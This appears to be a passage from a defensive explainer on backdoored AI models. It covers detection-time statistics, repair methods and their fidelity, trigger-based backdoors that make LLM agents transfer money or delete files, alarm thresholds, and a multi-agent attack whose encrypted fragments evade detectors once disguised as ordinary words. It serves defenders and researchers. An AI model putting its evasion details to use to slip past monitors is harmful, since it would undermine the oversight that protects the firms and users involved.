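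IBM's 2025 report gives a figure of 247 days for breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The 2026 average for all breaches is also 247 days, but this is a coincidence. A breach through shadow AI need not involve a compromised model, since an employee may paste confidential data into an ordinary chatbot.

### The bias from compromises nobody has found

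Both studies include only breaches that somebody discovered. This makes detection look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose five compromises began 200 days ago. Staff found three of them after 5, 10 and 15 days, and the other two are still hidden. The mean time to detection for the three known cases is 10 days. The median for all five is 15 days, because the third-fastest detection took 15 days. The mean for all five is at least (5 + 10 + 15 + 200 + 200) ÷ 5 = 86 days, and this minimum will rise while the last two remain hidden.

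Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, handles such unfinished cases. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the time they observed. Statisticians call this observation censored. A compromise that is still hidden at day 200 is also censored, because its time to detection is known only to be longer than 200 days.

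The usual technique, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works through the days on which something was found. On each such day, the analyst calculates what share of the compromises still hidden and under observation stayed hidden, then multiplies these shares together:

share still hidden after day t = product of (1 − found ÷ hidden just before), over all days up to t

| Day | Hidden just before | Found | Share still hidden afterwards |
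|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is day 15, when the share first falls to 50% or lower. The share then stays at 40% until day 200. The area under this curve up to day 200 is 86 days, the same as the lower limit on the mean.

The method becomes more useful when compromises start at different times. Suppose one of the two hidden cases began only 12 days ago. The analyst counts it as hidden on days 5 and 10, then removes it because its status on day 15 is not yet known. Only two cases are left just before day 15, so the detection that day cuts the share still hidden from 60% to 30%, and the median is still 15 days. Leaving the recent case out altogether would have lowered the median to 10 days.

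This calculation assumes that a case which drops out of observation is no harder to find than the others still hidden at that time. It also requires a list of the hidden cases, which is a much greater difficulty because a firm, unlike a hospital tracking which patients are alive, does not know which of its models have undiscovered backdoors. Survival analysis can correct a figure for cases that are known but unfinished, but it cannot correct for cases nobody suspects.

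Planting known compromises gets around this, because the firm knows when it planted each one and which are still undetected. Suppose it plants 50 backdoored models, the scanner catches 40 on arrival, and monitoring catches five more within 30 days. The share still undetected is 20% after the scan and 10% after 30 days. As with detection rates, the result holds only for the kinds of backdoor the firm knew how to plant.

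The bias can also make an improvement look like a failure. If a better detector finds the two old compromises on day 200, the average time to detection among known cases rises from 10 days to 86, although the firm is now safer. Better detection may also have contributed to the rise in Mandiant's median from 11 to 14 days. Over the same year, the share of intrusions that organisations noticed themselves rose from 43% to 52%, and some of these may have been old intrusions that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Kutscher attributes the longer median to attackers becoming better at avoiding detection, which is also plausible.

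The median time to detection can also hide the most harmful case. At its middle setting, the firm's scanner catches nine of ten compromised models on arrival, so the median is zero days. If the tenth stays in use for 300 days before anyone finds it, that model does all the harm and raises the mean to 30 days, but the median is still zero.

### What a dated incident shows

Matsuoka found no publicly confirmed backdoor in a released model's weights, so there is no such case to reconstruct yet. A 2025 attack on ordinary business software shows how much of a timeline investigators can recover when they have better evidence.

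Help Net Security describes a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, a set of programs companies use to run their operations. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a company's server without logging in. The dates below come from Mandiant's investigation.

| Stage | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Attackers successfully exploited the flaw | As early as August 2025 |
| Alarm | They sent emails claiming to have stolen documents and demanding money | September 2025 |

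Because only the months are known, the time from the earliest compromise to the first email could be from one to 60 days. The phrase "as early as" adds uncertainty, because investigators may later find an older trace. Dwell time also differs between victims. A company that attackers entered in September had a shorter dwell time than one they entered in August, if both received the email on the same day.

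The attackers raised the alarm themselves, so this dwell time reflects their plans more than the performance of anyone's detector. If they had wanted to keep reading documents, they would not have written. Containment and repair have no single date either, since each company had to secure its own servers. The same would be true of a poisoned model with many users. The site that distributes it could delete it within minutes, but every firm that had already downloaded it would still have to contain its own copy.

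### Ways to contain and repair a model

It is much harder to tell when a model has been repaired than when it was taken offline, because a backdoor may survive the attempted repair and not activate during later tests. The main options for mitigation differ in speed and in how certain the result is. The times below are rough assumptions for a firm that uses a medium-sized language model.

| Measure | Time needed | Main uncertainty |
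|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | Minutes to hours | Other copies may still be in use |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | Minutes to days | The earlier version may have the same backdoor |
| Filtering inputs | Hours to days | The filter may not recognise every trigger |
| Removing the backdoor | Hours to days | Part of the backdoor may survive |
| Retraining from the beginning | Weeks to months | The training data may still contain poison |

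Withdrawal is the fastest and most certain way to stop the harm, but the firm loses the service. Rollback restores the service quickly if the firm has an earlier version, but it works only if that version predates the compromise. In the example, the poison entered the training data on day 0, so going back to a version trained on the same data on day 30 would not remove it. The firm therefore needs to know when the compromise happened, and it can lose that information if it keeps logs only briefly.

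An input filter leaves the backdoor in the model but is meant to keep the trigger from reaching it. Reese and colleagues describe filters that reject suspicious inputs and filters that alter every input to try to disrupt any trigger it contains. Slightly blurring images is an example of the second type, since image triggers tend to be fine, sharp patterns. Filters suit a firm that must keep using a model while it prepares a better solution. Reese and colleagues suggest using a lightweight filter to reject suspicious inputs immediately, then using the rejected inputs in a slower correction of the model.

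Retraining gives the cleanest result if the developer has found all the poisoned data. A firm that only downloads models has neither the training data nor the computing power to retrain one, so it would replace the model with one from another source.

Backdoor removal changes the model's existing weights. In SEAM, a method from TrojAI, the defender first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which makes it forget both its proper task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method, Tele-LoRA, uses a second network, trained on known backdoored models, to predict which weight changes will suppress the backdoor. This network takes as input the suspect model's internal responses to harmless sentences. Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger.

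If the firm knows the trigger, it can test the repaired model directly. If the attack fails on all of 300 independent triggered inputs, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Without knowing the trigger, the firm has no comparable test, so replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

### Fidelity

A repair that erases a backdoor by ruining the model is useless, so TrojAI scored repairs on both counts. Its measure, fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of the model's normal ability that remained:

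fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair reduces attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 60% to 57%. It removes (95 − 19) ÷ 95 = 0.8 of the attack's success and keeps 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95 of the accuracy. Its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, on a scale where a perfect repair scores 1.

Very different repairs can have the same fidelity. A repair that eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy from 60% to 45.6% would also score 0.76, though the model might then be too inaccurate to use. The model in the first example would be almost as accurate as before but still open to attack, with a remaining attack success of 19%. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm should therefore look at attack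 success and accuracy separately before deciding whether to return a model to service.

TrojAI got its best results on images. In a June 2024 test, a method from the research institute SRI International had a fidelity of 0.97. The method compares the model's internal response to each input with its responses to 300 clean reference images, and corrects the response if a trigger appears to have caused it. Attack success fell to 7%, and the backdoored models were still 96% accurate. A version that only rejected suspicious images scored 0.79, and a simple method that removes some of the model's weights scored 0.52.

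The 0.97 result has two limitations for a firm. The method was trained on 288 image classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, and a firm facing a new kind of attack would have no such collection. The method also works by correcting the model's responses during use, so someone who copied the weights without the correction would still have a backdoored model.

The results for language models were far worse. TrojAI measured their normal ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time after the repair.

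Even 0.52 overstates what the best entry achieved, because the average includes clean models, for which NIST sets the attack part of the formula to 1. A program that does nothing therefore scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one. Judging from the exam averages on the leaderboard, about three in seven of the models were clean, so doing nothing would score about 0.43. If the best entry left the clean models' abilities intact, its average fidelity on the backdoored models was about 0.16. If it harmed the clean models, that figure would be somewhat higher.

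Another entry cut attack success further, to about 41%, but the models' average exam score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The entry's fidelity was 0.30, lower than the score for doing nothing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The programme's methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A firm can therefore give an exact date for containing a compromised language model, but a repair date means only that the model passed certain tests.

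### The never-poisoned twin

When a repair lowers a model's accuracy, which is one part of fidelity, removing the backdoor may have caused the loss, or the same treatment might have lowered any model's accuracy.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate these with a control. They train a twin of the backdoored model from the same recipe but without the poison, then apply the same repair to both. In most of their tests the twin had up to ten poisoned images, because the benchmark they used does not accept zero, but they checked that no working backdoor resulted. They call the accuracy the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing goods.

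They tested eight repair methods on image classifiers with the BadNets attack. Seven of them also reduced the twin's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.13 percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning to 5.70 points for I-BAU. Two of the seven reduced the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's. The eighth method usually destroyed the twin.

The researchers also found cases in which a repair seemed to make a model more accurate. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which improves its final accuracy. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor defences, the settings schedule the first reduction in adjustment size for the end of training, so it never takes effect. The backdoored models are therefore less accurate than they should be before the repair. A repair that includes some ordinary training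 makes up part of the difference, which the benchmark records as a gain.

To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of two attacks and measured the effect of three related repair methods on the twins. The twins for the WaNet attack gained 1.84 points on average with the faulty schedule and lost 0.78 with the normal one. For BadNets, the twins gained 2.08 points with the faulty schedule and lost 0.50 with the normal one. The twins had no backdoor to remove, so the gain came from the schedule. Of the 48 defence papers that the researchers read in full, two relied mainly on such cases to claim that repair has no downside.

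In the fidelity example, accuracy fell from 60% to 57%. If a twin fell from 60% to 58% under the same repair, two of the three points lost would be due to the treatment itself. The remaining point should not be attributed to removing the backdoor, because Xu and colleagues show that poisoning can also affect where a model starts, and a comparison with a twin can't separate this effect from that of the removal. They therefore report the twin's loss, called the tare, alongside the usual accuracy loss without subtracting it.

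The tare is the damage a repair does to a clean model after a false alarm, so the hypothetical firm can use it directly. One method, Neural Cleanse, repairs a model only if its own detector raises an alarm. When the researchers forced the repair on clean twins, it lowered their accuracy by 3.40 points. The damage also depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. A method that combines fine-tuning with removing parts of the network lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it. These figures are for small image classifiers, so the damage to a language model could be quite different.

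### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A firm could repair every model it downloads, without knowing which ones are compromised, if the repair did little harm to clean models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a repair of this kind on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, working as an agent with tools for tasks such as banking and email.

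The researchers first played the attacker and installed a backdoor. For example, a certain location, language or range of internet addresses would make the agent transfer money or delete a file. They then played a defender who knew nothing about this backdoor. The defender installed a second backdoor with his own trigger, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping that unlearning the known backdoor would also remove the unknown one.

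In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived fully or partly, and in the remaining cases the original trigger set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's.

Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original attack. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs. The first method looks better, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. It also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Before any training, that rate was only between 50% and 69%.

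An attacker can make the treatment less effective by installing several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them, but the full treatment still worked in 19 of 21 cases. In a further test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Unlearning that backdoor directly also disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%).

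Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger inside the model even after its behaviour had returned to normal. Words connected with the trigger were still among those that the model's intermediate layers favoured. Whether this model counts as repaired depends on whether a firm requires only normal behaviour or also the removal of every trace.

These experiments covered one model and a limited set of triggers, and none of the backdoors was designed to resist the treatment. Huang and colleagues could tell when the treatment had worked because they had installed the original backdoor and could test its trigger. A real defender would not know the trigger, so they could not tell a successful run from a failed one.

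The hypothetical firm would have to treat all 10,000 models a year to reach the ten compromised ones. If each model lost four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary tasks, 9,990 clean models would become worse. The scanner's middle setting leads to about 109 investigations a year and leaves the clean models unchanged. Treating every model makes more sense for a firm that depends on one or two models, particularly if it doubts that any scanner would recognise the backdoor it fears. A firm could also treat only the models that its scanner flags and its specialists cannot clear, which would make far fewer clean models less accurate.

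## Choosing how sensitive a detector should be

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more compromises but raises more false alarms. A firm therefore has to decide how many extra false alarms it will accept for each additional compromise it catches. If it can estimate how much money a false alarm and a missed compromise each cost, it can calculate which threshold costs least overall.

### The expected-cost rule

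The expected cost of a detector's mistakes over a year is

expected cost = false alarms × cost of a false alarm + misses × cost of a miss

For the hypothetical firm, a false alarm costs $500, mostly in staff time and delay, and a miss costs $200,000.

| | Strict | Middle | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Missed compromises per year | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cost of false alarms | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
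| Cost of misses | $600,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost | $605,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 |

The middle setting is the cheapest. Without a scanner, the firm would miss all ten compromised models and lose $2 million.

The cheapest setting depends on how much a false alarm costs. At $5,000 per false alarm, the strict setting is cheapest at $650,000, compared with $700,000 for the middle setting and $2.56 million for the sensitive one. At $100 per false alarm, the sensitive setting is cheapest at $110,000, compared with $210,000 for the middle setting and $601,000 for the strict one. The middle setting is cheapest when a false alarm costs between about $350 and $4,450.

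A detector with an adjustable threshold has many possible settings, and a general rule saves the firm from pricing each one. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The expected cost per model examined is

(1 − b) × f × false-alarm cost + b × (1 − d) × miss cost

Suppose the firm lowers the threshold slightly, so that f rises by Δf and d rises by Δd. False alarms then cost (1 − b) × Δf × false-alarm cost more, and misses cost b × Δd × miss cost less. The change saves money as long as

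Δd ÷ Δf > (false-alarm cost ÷ miss cost) × ((1 − b) ÷ b)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. This curve is usually steep at first and then flattens, so the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to the value on the right side.

For the firm, that value is (500 ÷ 200,000) × (9,990 ÷ 10), or about 2.5, so each extra percentage point of false positives must bring at least 2.5 extra points of detection. Moving from the strict to the middle setting is worthwhile because it adds 20 points of detection for 0.9 points of false positives, a slope of about 22. Moving on to the sensitive setting adds 7 points of detection for 4 points of false positives, a slope of 1.75, which is too low to justify the change.

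*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies this kind of analysis to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks, and includes the option of disregarding the detector. In its main example, a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and the detector has five settings, with detection rates from 60% to 72%. If fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, ignoring every alarm is cheapest. If more than 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion is cheaper than using the detector.

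They also took a base rate from a 1998 test by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test simulated traffic at an air force base, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 sessions in a day. At that rate, the most sensitive of the five settings is best. It would miss 12 intrusions and raise about 100 false alarms, and the misses would account for 98% of the cost.

Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that nobody should choose a detector by its AUC or its false-alarm rate alone. The two invented detectors both have an AUC of 0.9 but would cost the hypothetical firm very different amounts. Detector A ranks 80% of compromised models above every clean one, while detector B ranks 80% of clean models below every compromised one. At its best threshold, A would cost the firm $400,000 a year, all from two misses. B would cost about $1 million, because its cheapest threshold catches every compromised model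 but wrongly flags 20% of clean ones.

### Simplifications in the rule

The formula assumes that a caught compromise costs nothing. Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge this. They count an intrusion as detected only if the detector finds it before it does damage, and they assume the response works immediately. A firm that catches some compromises late can replace the cost of a miss with the difference in cost between a missed compromise and a caught one. If a caught compromise still cost $50,000, the difference would be $150,000 and the required slope would rise from 2.5 to 3.3, but the middle setting would still be the cheapest.

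The formula also assigns the same cost to every false alarm, although alarm fatigue can make the 500th more harmful than the tenth. At the sensitive setting, the firm would lose another $19,400 a year for each 1% of real alarms that staff wrongly dismissed.

The cost of running the detector is also missing. It matters when a firm compares different scanners, but doesn't affect the choice between thresholds on the same scanner. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes a broader framework that converts computing resources, labour and the damage from attacks into dollars, and includes time as well as accuracy.

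Expected cost is an average, so a firm that could go bankrupt from one very expensive miss might reasonably pay the extra $60,000 a year for the sensitive setting.

The firm cannot know the base rate or the cost of a miss exactly, but rough estimates may be enough. If the other figures stay the same, the middle setting is cheapest for any miss cost between about $22,500 and $285,000. It is also cheapest if between two and 14 of the 10,000 models are compromised. With 30 compromised models, the sensitive setting would be cheaper by about $220,000, and the firm might not be able to tell from its records whether it has ten or 30.

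### Working to a fixed number of alarms

A firm that cannot estimate the loss from a missed compromise may still know how many alarms its staff can investigate. It can then choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of alarms within that limit. When compromises are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the highest false-positive rate the firm can accept is roughly the number of alarms its staff can investigate divided by the number of cases examined.

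On the network that Erbacher described, a detector examines about 120 million packets an hour, and an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour. One analyst could therefore keep up only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one packet in ten million. Erbacher also cites a survey of security executives at large companies, in which 37% said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is about 14 an hour, slightly more than one analyst could check even working around the clock. But 64% of the alerts were redundant, and removing those would leave about five an hour.

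Treating an alarm budget as fixed can be expensive. Suppose the hypothetical firm has 300 hours a year for investigations, enough for 100 alarms at three hours each. The middle setting produces 109 alarms, so to stay within budget the firm would have to use the strict setting, which produces 17. About 250 hours would go unused, and the expected cost of mistakes would be $355,000 higher than at the middle setting. The firm could instead keep the middle setting and pay a specialist $2,430 for the 27 hours needed to check the nine alarms over budget.

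Even without the extra hours, the firm could use the middle setting and investigate a random 100 of the 109 alarms. It would catch 8.3 compromised models on average, compared with seven at the strict setting. Investigating the 100 models with the highest scores would probably catch even more.

An alarm budget can also be too large. A team with time for 600 alarms could use the sensitive setting, which costs the firm $60,000 more a year than the middle one if the staff have other useful work to do. Such a budget therefore suits a firm that can't change its staffing soon, but it doesn't show whether the staffing is right.

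### Intrusion-detection capability

Gu, Fogla and colleagues object in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* that the cost of a miss is usually a subjective guess. They propose a measure that needs no cost estimates: the fraction by which the detector's verdict reduces uncertainty about whether a case is compromised.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability b, the entropy in bits is

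H = −b × log₂ b − (1 − b) × log₂(1 − b)

Entropy is 1 bit when b is 50% and falls towards zero as the answer becomes more certain. Before the scan, each of the firm's models has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, which gives an entropy of 0.01141 bits. At the middle setting, the chance becomes 8% after an alarm and 0.01% after silence. Averaged over all models, the remaining entropy is 0.00595 bits. The capability is then

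(uncertainty before − uncertainty after) ÷ uncertainty before = (0.01141 − 0.00595) ÷ 0.01141 = 0.48

Capability is scored from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The firm's detector scores 0.51 on its strict setting and 0.35 on its sensitive setting. If the firm maximised capability, it would choose the strict setting and pay $355,000 a year more than it needed to.

When compromises are rare, a detector's capability depends heavily on its false-positive rate. Gu and colleagues give the example of a detector with false-positive and miss rates of 10% each, where the base rate is 0.001%. Its capability is 0.14. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises that to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

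| Method | What the firm must know besides the error rates | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Base rate, false-alarm cost, miss cost | Middle |
| Budget of 100 alarms a year | Number of cases, staff capacity | Strict |
| Capability | Base rate | Strict |

Capability is the same whether a false alarm costs $100 or $5,000. It is objective in that two analysts with the same data will get the same result, but a firm still has to weigh misses against false alarms. A firm that picks the strict setting over the middle one is acting as if a miss costs less than 45 false alarms, because only then is the strict setting cheaper.

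At extreme cost ratios, detectors with different error rates all have the same expected cost. Gu and colleagues also criticise the expected-cost method for this, but the result seems correct. If misses cost the firm so little that it should ignore every alarm, no detector is worth more than another.

The two methods can also agree closely. Gu and colleagues analysed a smooth curve that Gaffney and Ulvila had used in 2001 to approximate a detector from the 1998 test. They found that capability was highest at a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, where the detector catches 68% of intrusions. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, applying the slope rule to the same curve gives a false-positive rate of about 0.04% and a detection rate of about 69%. The curve bends sharply near these points, so a wide range of cost ratios would lead to almost the same threshold.

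Capability and an alarm budget can lead to very different choices. In another test, Gu and colleagues compared two detectors on web traffic in which about one packet in 100,000 was malicious. They generated the attacks with a tool meant to evade Snort, one of the two detectors.

| | PAYL | Snort |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Detection rate | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Malicious packets caught per 100 million | 108 | 12 |
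| False alarms per 100 million | 70,000 | 67 |

PAYL scores better than Snort on capability, but a team that could check only a few hundred alarms would have to use Snort or raise PAYL's threshold. Gu and colleagues present capability as a complement to cost analysis for organisations without a good model of their risks. They also suggest a version that gives more weight to the more expensive mistake, but an organisation would have to estimate costs to use it.

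### Two-stage screening

Adding a second detector can reduce false alarms without raising the first one's threshold. In two-stage screening, a cheap detector examines every case, and a slower or more expensive one examines only the cases the first flags. People investigate a case only if both detectors flag it.

Suppose the hypothetical firm uses its scanner's sensitive setting for the first stage, which flags about 509 models. Its second detector catches 95% of compromised models, wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and costs $20 per model to run. If the two detectors make their errors independently, then

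- combined detection rate = 97% × 95% = 92%
- combined false-positive rate = 5% × 2% = 0.1%

The firm would miss 0.8 compromised models a year and investigate ten false alarms. Its expected cost would be about $172,000, including $10,000 for the second detector, compared with $250,000 for the middle setting alone. Running the second detector on all 10,000 models would cost $200,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a badly trained but harmless model may look suspicious to both detectors. The second detector would wrongly flag about 200 of the firm's 9,990 clean models. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, only ten of those 200 are among the 500 clean models that the first stage has flagged. If all 200 are, the firm has 200 false alarms instead of ten, and its expected cost rises to about $267,000, more than the middle setting costs with no second stage. Real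 scanners shared errors in the tests by Qin and colleagues, where three scanners for model files wrongly flagged the same 21 popular files.

Shared misses have the opposite effect here. A compromise gets through if either stage misses it, so there are fewer misses in total when both stages miss the same compromises. With complete overlap, the combined detection rate would be 95% instead of 92%. The firm therefore needs to know how the second detector performs on models that the first has flagged, which a test on a fresh random sample would not measure.

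A firm can also combine detectors by investigating a case if either one raises an alarm. This increases the detection rate but causes more false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney compared this policy with waiting for both alarms, for independent detectors. When intrusions are very rare, waiting for both has a lower expected cost. At the base rate from the 1998 test, responding to either has a lower expected cost, and adding a second detector as good as the first cuts that cost by more than two-thirds. Adding a worse detector, with a detection rate of only 50%, still cuts it by almost half.

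With this policy, a second detector helps only if it catches intrusions that the first misses. In the 1998 example, the first detector misses 28% of intrusions. An equally good, independent second detector would catch 72% of those, reducing the misses to 8%. If both missed the same intrusions, the second would add nothing. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, describe a measure of this called relative detection power, which is the number of attacks that a new tool catches and all existing tools miss, divided by the total number of attacks. In the example, it would be 20% for the independent detector and zero for the one with identical misses. Pendleton and colleagues point out that a firm can measure this only on attacks it already knows about.

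### Attackers who know the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can change both the base rate and the detection rate. The calculations so far treat both as fixed, as though models were compromised by chance.

Suppose adaptive attackers, who adjust their models until the scanner no longer flags them, halve the detection rate at every setting. The firm's expected cost would be about $1.3 million at the strict setting, $1.15 million at the middle and $1.28 million at the sensitive one. The middle setting would still cost the least, but more than four times as much as before.

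The best choice changes if a low threshold is harder to evade than a high one. This is plausible, because an attacker who hides a backdoor more thoroughly may also weaken it, as happened in the experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues. If adaptive attackers reduced the detection rate to 50% at the middle setting but only to 85% at the sensitive setting, the middle setting would cost $1.05 million and the sensitive one $550,000.

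The base rate can move in either direction. An attacker who can upload models for free may respond to a good scanner by trying more often. If the attacker submits ten different models and the scanner's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% at the middle setting and 26% at the sensitive one. The extra attempts also raise the base rate, which lowers the slope the rule requires and favours a more sensitive setting.

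A sensitive scanner might instead lead attackers to look for easier targets. For this firm, deterrence alone would not justify the sensitive setting, because its false alarms would cost $250,000 a year even if nobody attacked. The middle setting costs the same amount with ten compromised models.

The firm can still use the expected-cost rule against such attackers, but it should compare settings using the rates it expects after they have adapted. Tests on existing backdoors do not provide those rates. Keeping the threshold secret makes adaptation harder, though an attacker with a copy of the scanner can still try to lower his model's score as far as possible.

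### Combining evidence over time

A detector that monitors a model in use can combine weak evidence from many answers before it raises an alarm. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but a compromised model can do harm in the meantime.

Suppose a monitor gives every answer a suspicion score. Answers from a clean model have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a compromise, the average rises to 0.5. A single score says little, because 31% of clean answers also score above 0.5. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

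1. It starts with a total of zero.
2. For each score x, it adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the total. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the score is after the compromise, divided by how probable it is before.
3. If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero.
4. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

| Score | Amount added | New total |
|---|---|---|
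| −0.6 | −0.425 | 0 (after the reset) |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| −0.3 | −0.275 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.8 |

While the model is clean, the amount added averages −0.125, so the total stays near zero. After the compromise, the amount added averages +0.125 and the total tends to climb. Without the reset, the total would become very negative over a long clean period, and many suspicious answers would be needed to bring it back to zero.

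A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to reach. To a first approximation,

average delay = ln(average number of observations between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation is the average amount each score adds after the compromise. For a shift in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it equals half the square of the shift, here 0.5² ÷ 2 = 0.125. If the firm accepts one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is 6.9 ÷ 0.125, or about 55 observations. If it accepts one per 100,000, the delay is 11.5 ÷ 0.125, or about 92.

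The formula overstates the delay for a shift this small because it assumes a higher threshold than the detector needs. A more precise approximation gives delays of about 31 and 67 observations. In both calculations, making false alarms 100 times rarer adds about 36 or 37 observations to the delay.

Raising the alarm threshold is often worthwhile. Suppose the monitor checks 1,000 answers a day and each false alarm costs $500. A lower threshold that causes one false alarm a day costs $182,500 a year, while a higher one that causes one every 100 days costs about $1,800. The higher threshold delays a real alarm by 37 answers, or less than an hour. If the firm has one such compromise a year, the lower threshold saves money only if each additional harmful answer costs more than about $4,900.

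Information falls with the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. This is a serious problem for backdoors. If 1% of messages contain the trigger, the average shift falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the formula gives a delay of about 550,000 observations. CUSUM suits a lasting change in all of a model's answers better than a mild change in a few of them. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and that the firm knows roughly how a compromise would change them.

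### Early detection of a backdoor split among agents

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between raising alarms early and avoiding false ones in an attack on a group of cooperating agents. A manager agent divides a task among three others, which use tools to look up information. The attacker has tampered with four of the tools, and each adds one piece of an encrypted program to its normal output. After the agents finish, a separate component controlled by the attacker collects the pieces, decrypts them and runs the program. A defender who raises an alarm while the agents are working can still prevent this by keeping the agents' records from reaching that component.

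The researchers recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each, with five language models and two sets of tools. No fragment appeared in 1,101 runs. Fragments appeared but the attack failed in 553, and the attack succeeded in 428. The detector was a conventional machine-learning classifier that used statistics of the text so far, such as its length and how random its characters looked.

The researchers trained the main version of the detector on partial runs and set its threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments. The detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps remaining. It was reacting to attacks rather than predicting them, since it almost never raised an alarm before the first fragment appeared.

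The 1% budget leaves out the failed attacks, which the study also classifies as safe. Across all safe runs, the false-positive rate was 27.6%, which implies the detector flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. A firm would probably want to know about these attacks, since somebody had tampered with its tools. In normal use, few runs would contain fragments, so the overall false-positive rate would be much closer to 1%. A service with 100,000 runs a day would still have about 1,000 false alarms.

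Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested stricter thresholds on a different version of the detector, which they had trained only on complete runs.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, runs without fragments | False alarms, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
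| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 delayed alarms and caused the detector to miss an additional 13% of attacks. It prevented only about two false alarms in 1,101 runs without fragments, too few to show a reliable difference. Almost all of the reduction in false alarms came from failed attacks, so the stricter threshold is attractive only to a firm that considers alarms on those attacks a nuisance.

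The attacker's program starts only after the last step, so an alarm three steps before the end is as useful as one 12 steps before, if the defender can stop the run in time. The earlier alarm would be much more valuable if the attack did harm during the run. Fernandez Arias and colleagues note that the safety margin would disappear if the fragments could assemble themselves without the final step.

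The detector could react quickly because encrypted text is easy to spot. At the same 1% budget, a simpler detector that looked at only one tool output at a time caught 94% to 100% of the attacks, depending on whether it could use the output's length. A single output contained so much information that there was little need to accumulate more, as CUSUM does.

The researchers then disguised the fragments as ordinary English words in the recorded runs and retrained the detectors on the altered runs. At the same budget, detection fell to between 30% and 78%, and the typical first alarm came at step 5 or 6. Reading the whole run helped only when the detectors could not use text length, in which case the full-run version caught 44% of attacks and the single-output version caught 30%. An attacker could therefore greatly reduce the detection rate by disguising the fragments, even though the detectors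 had been trained on the disguise.

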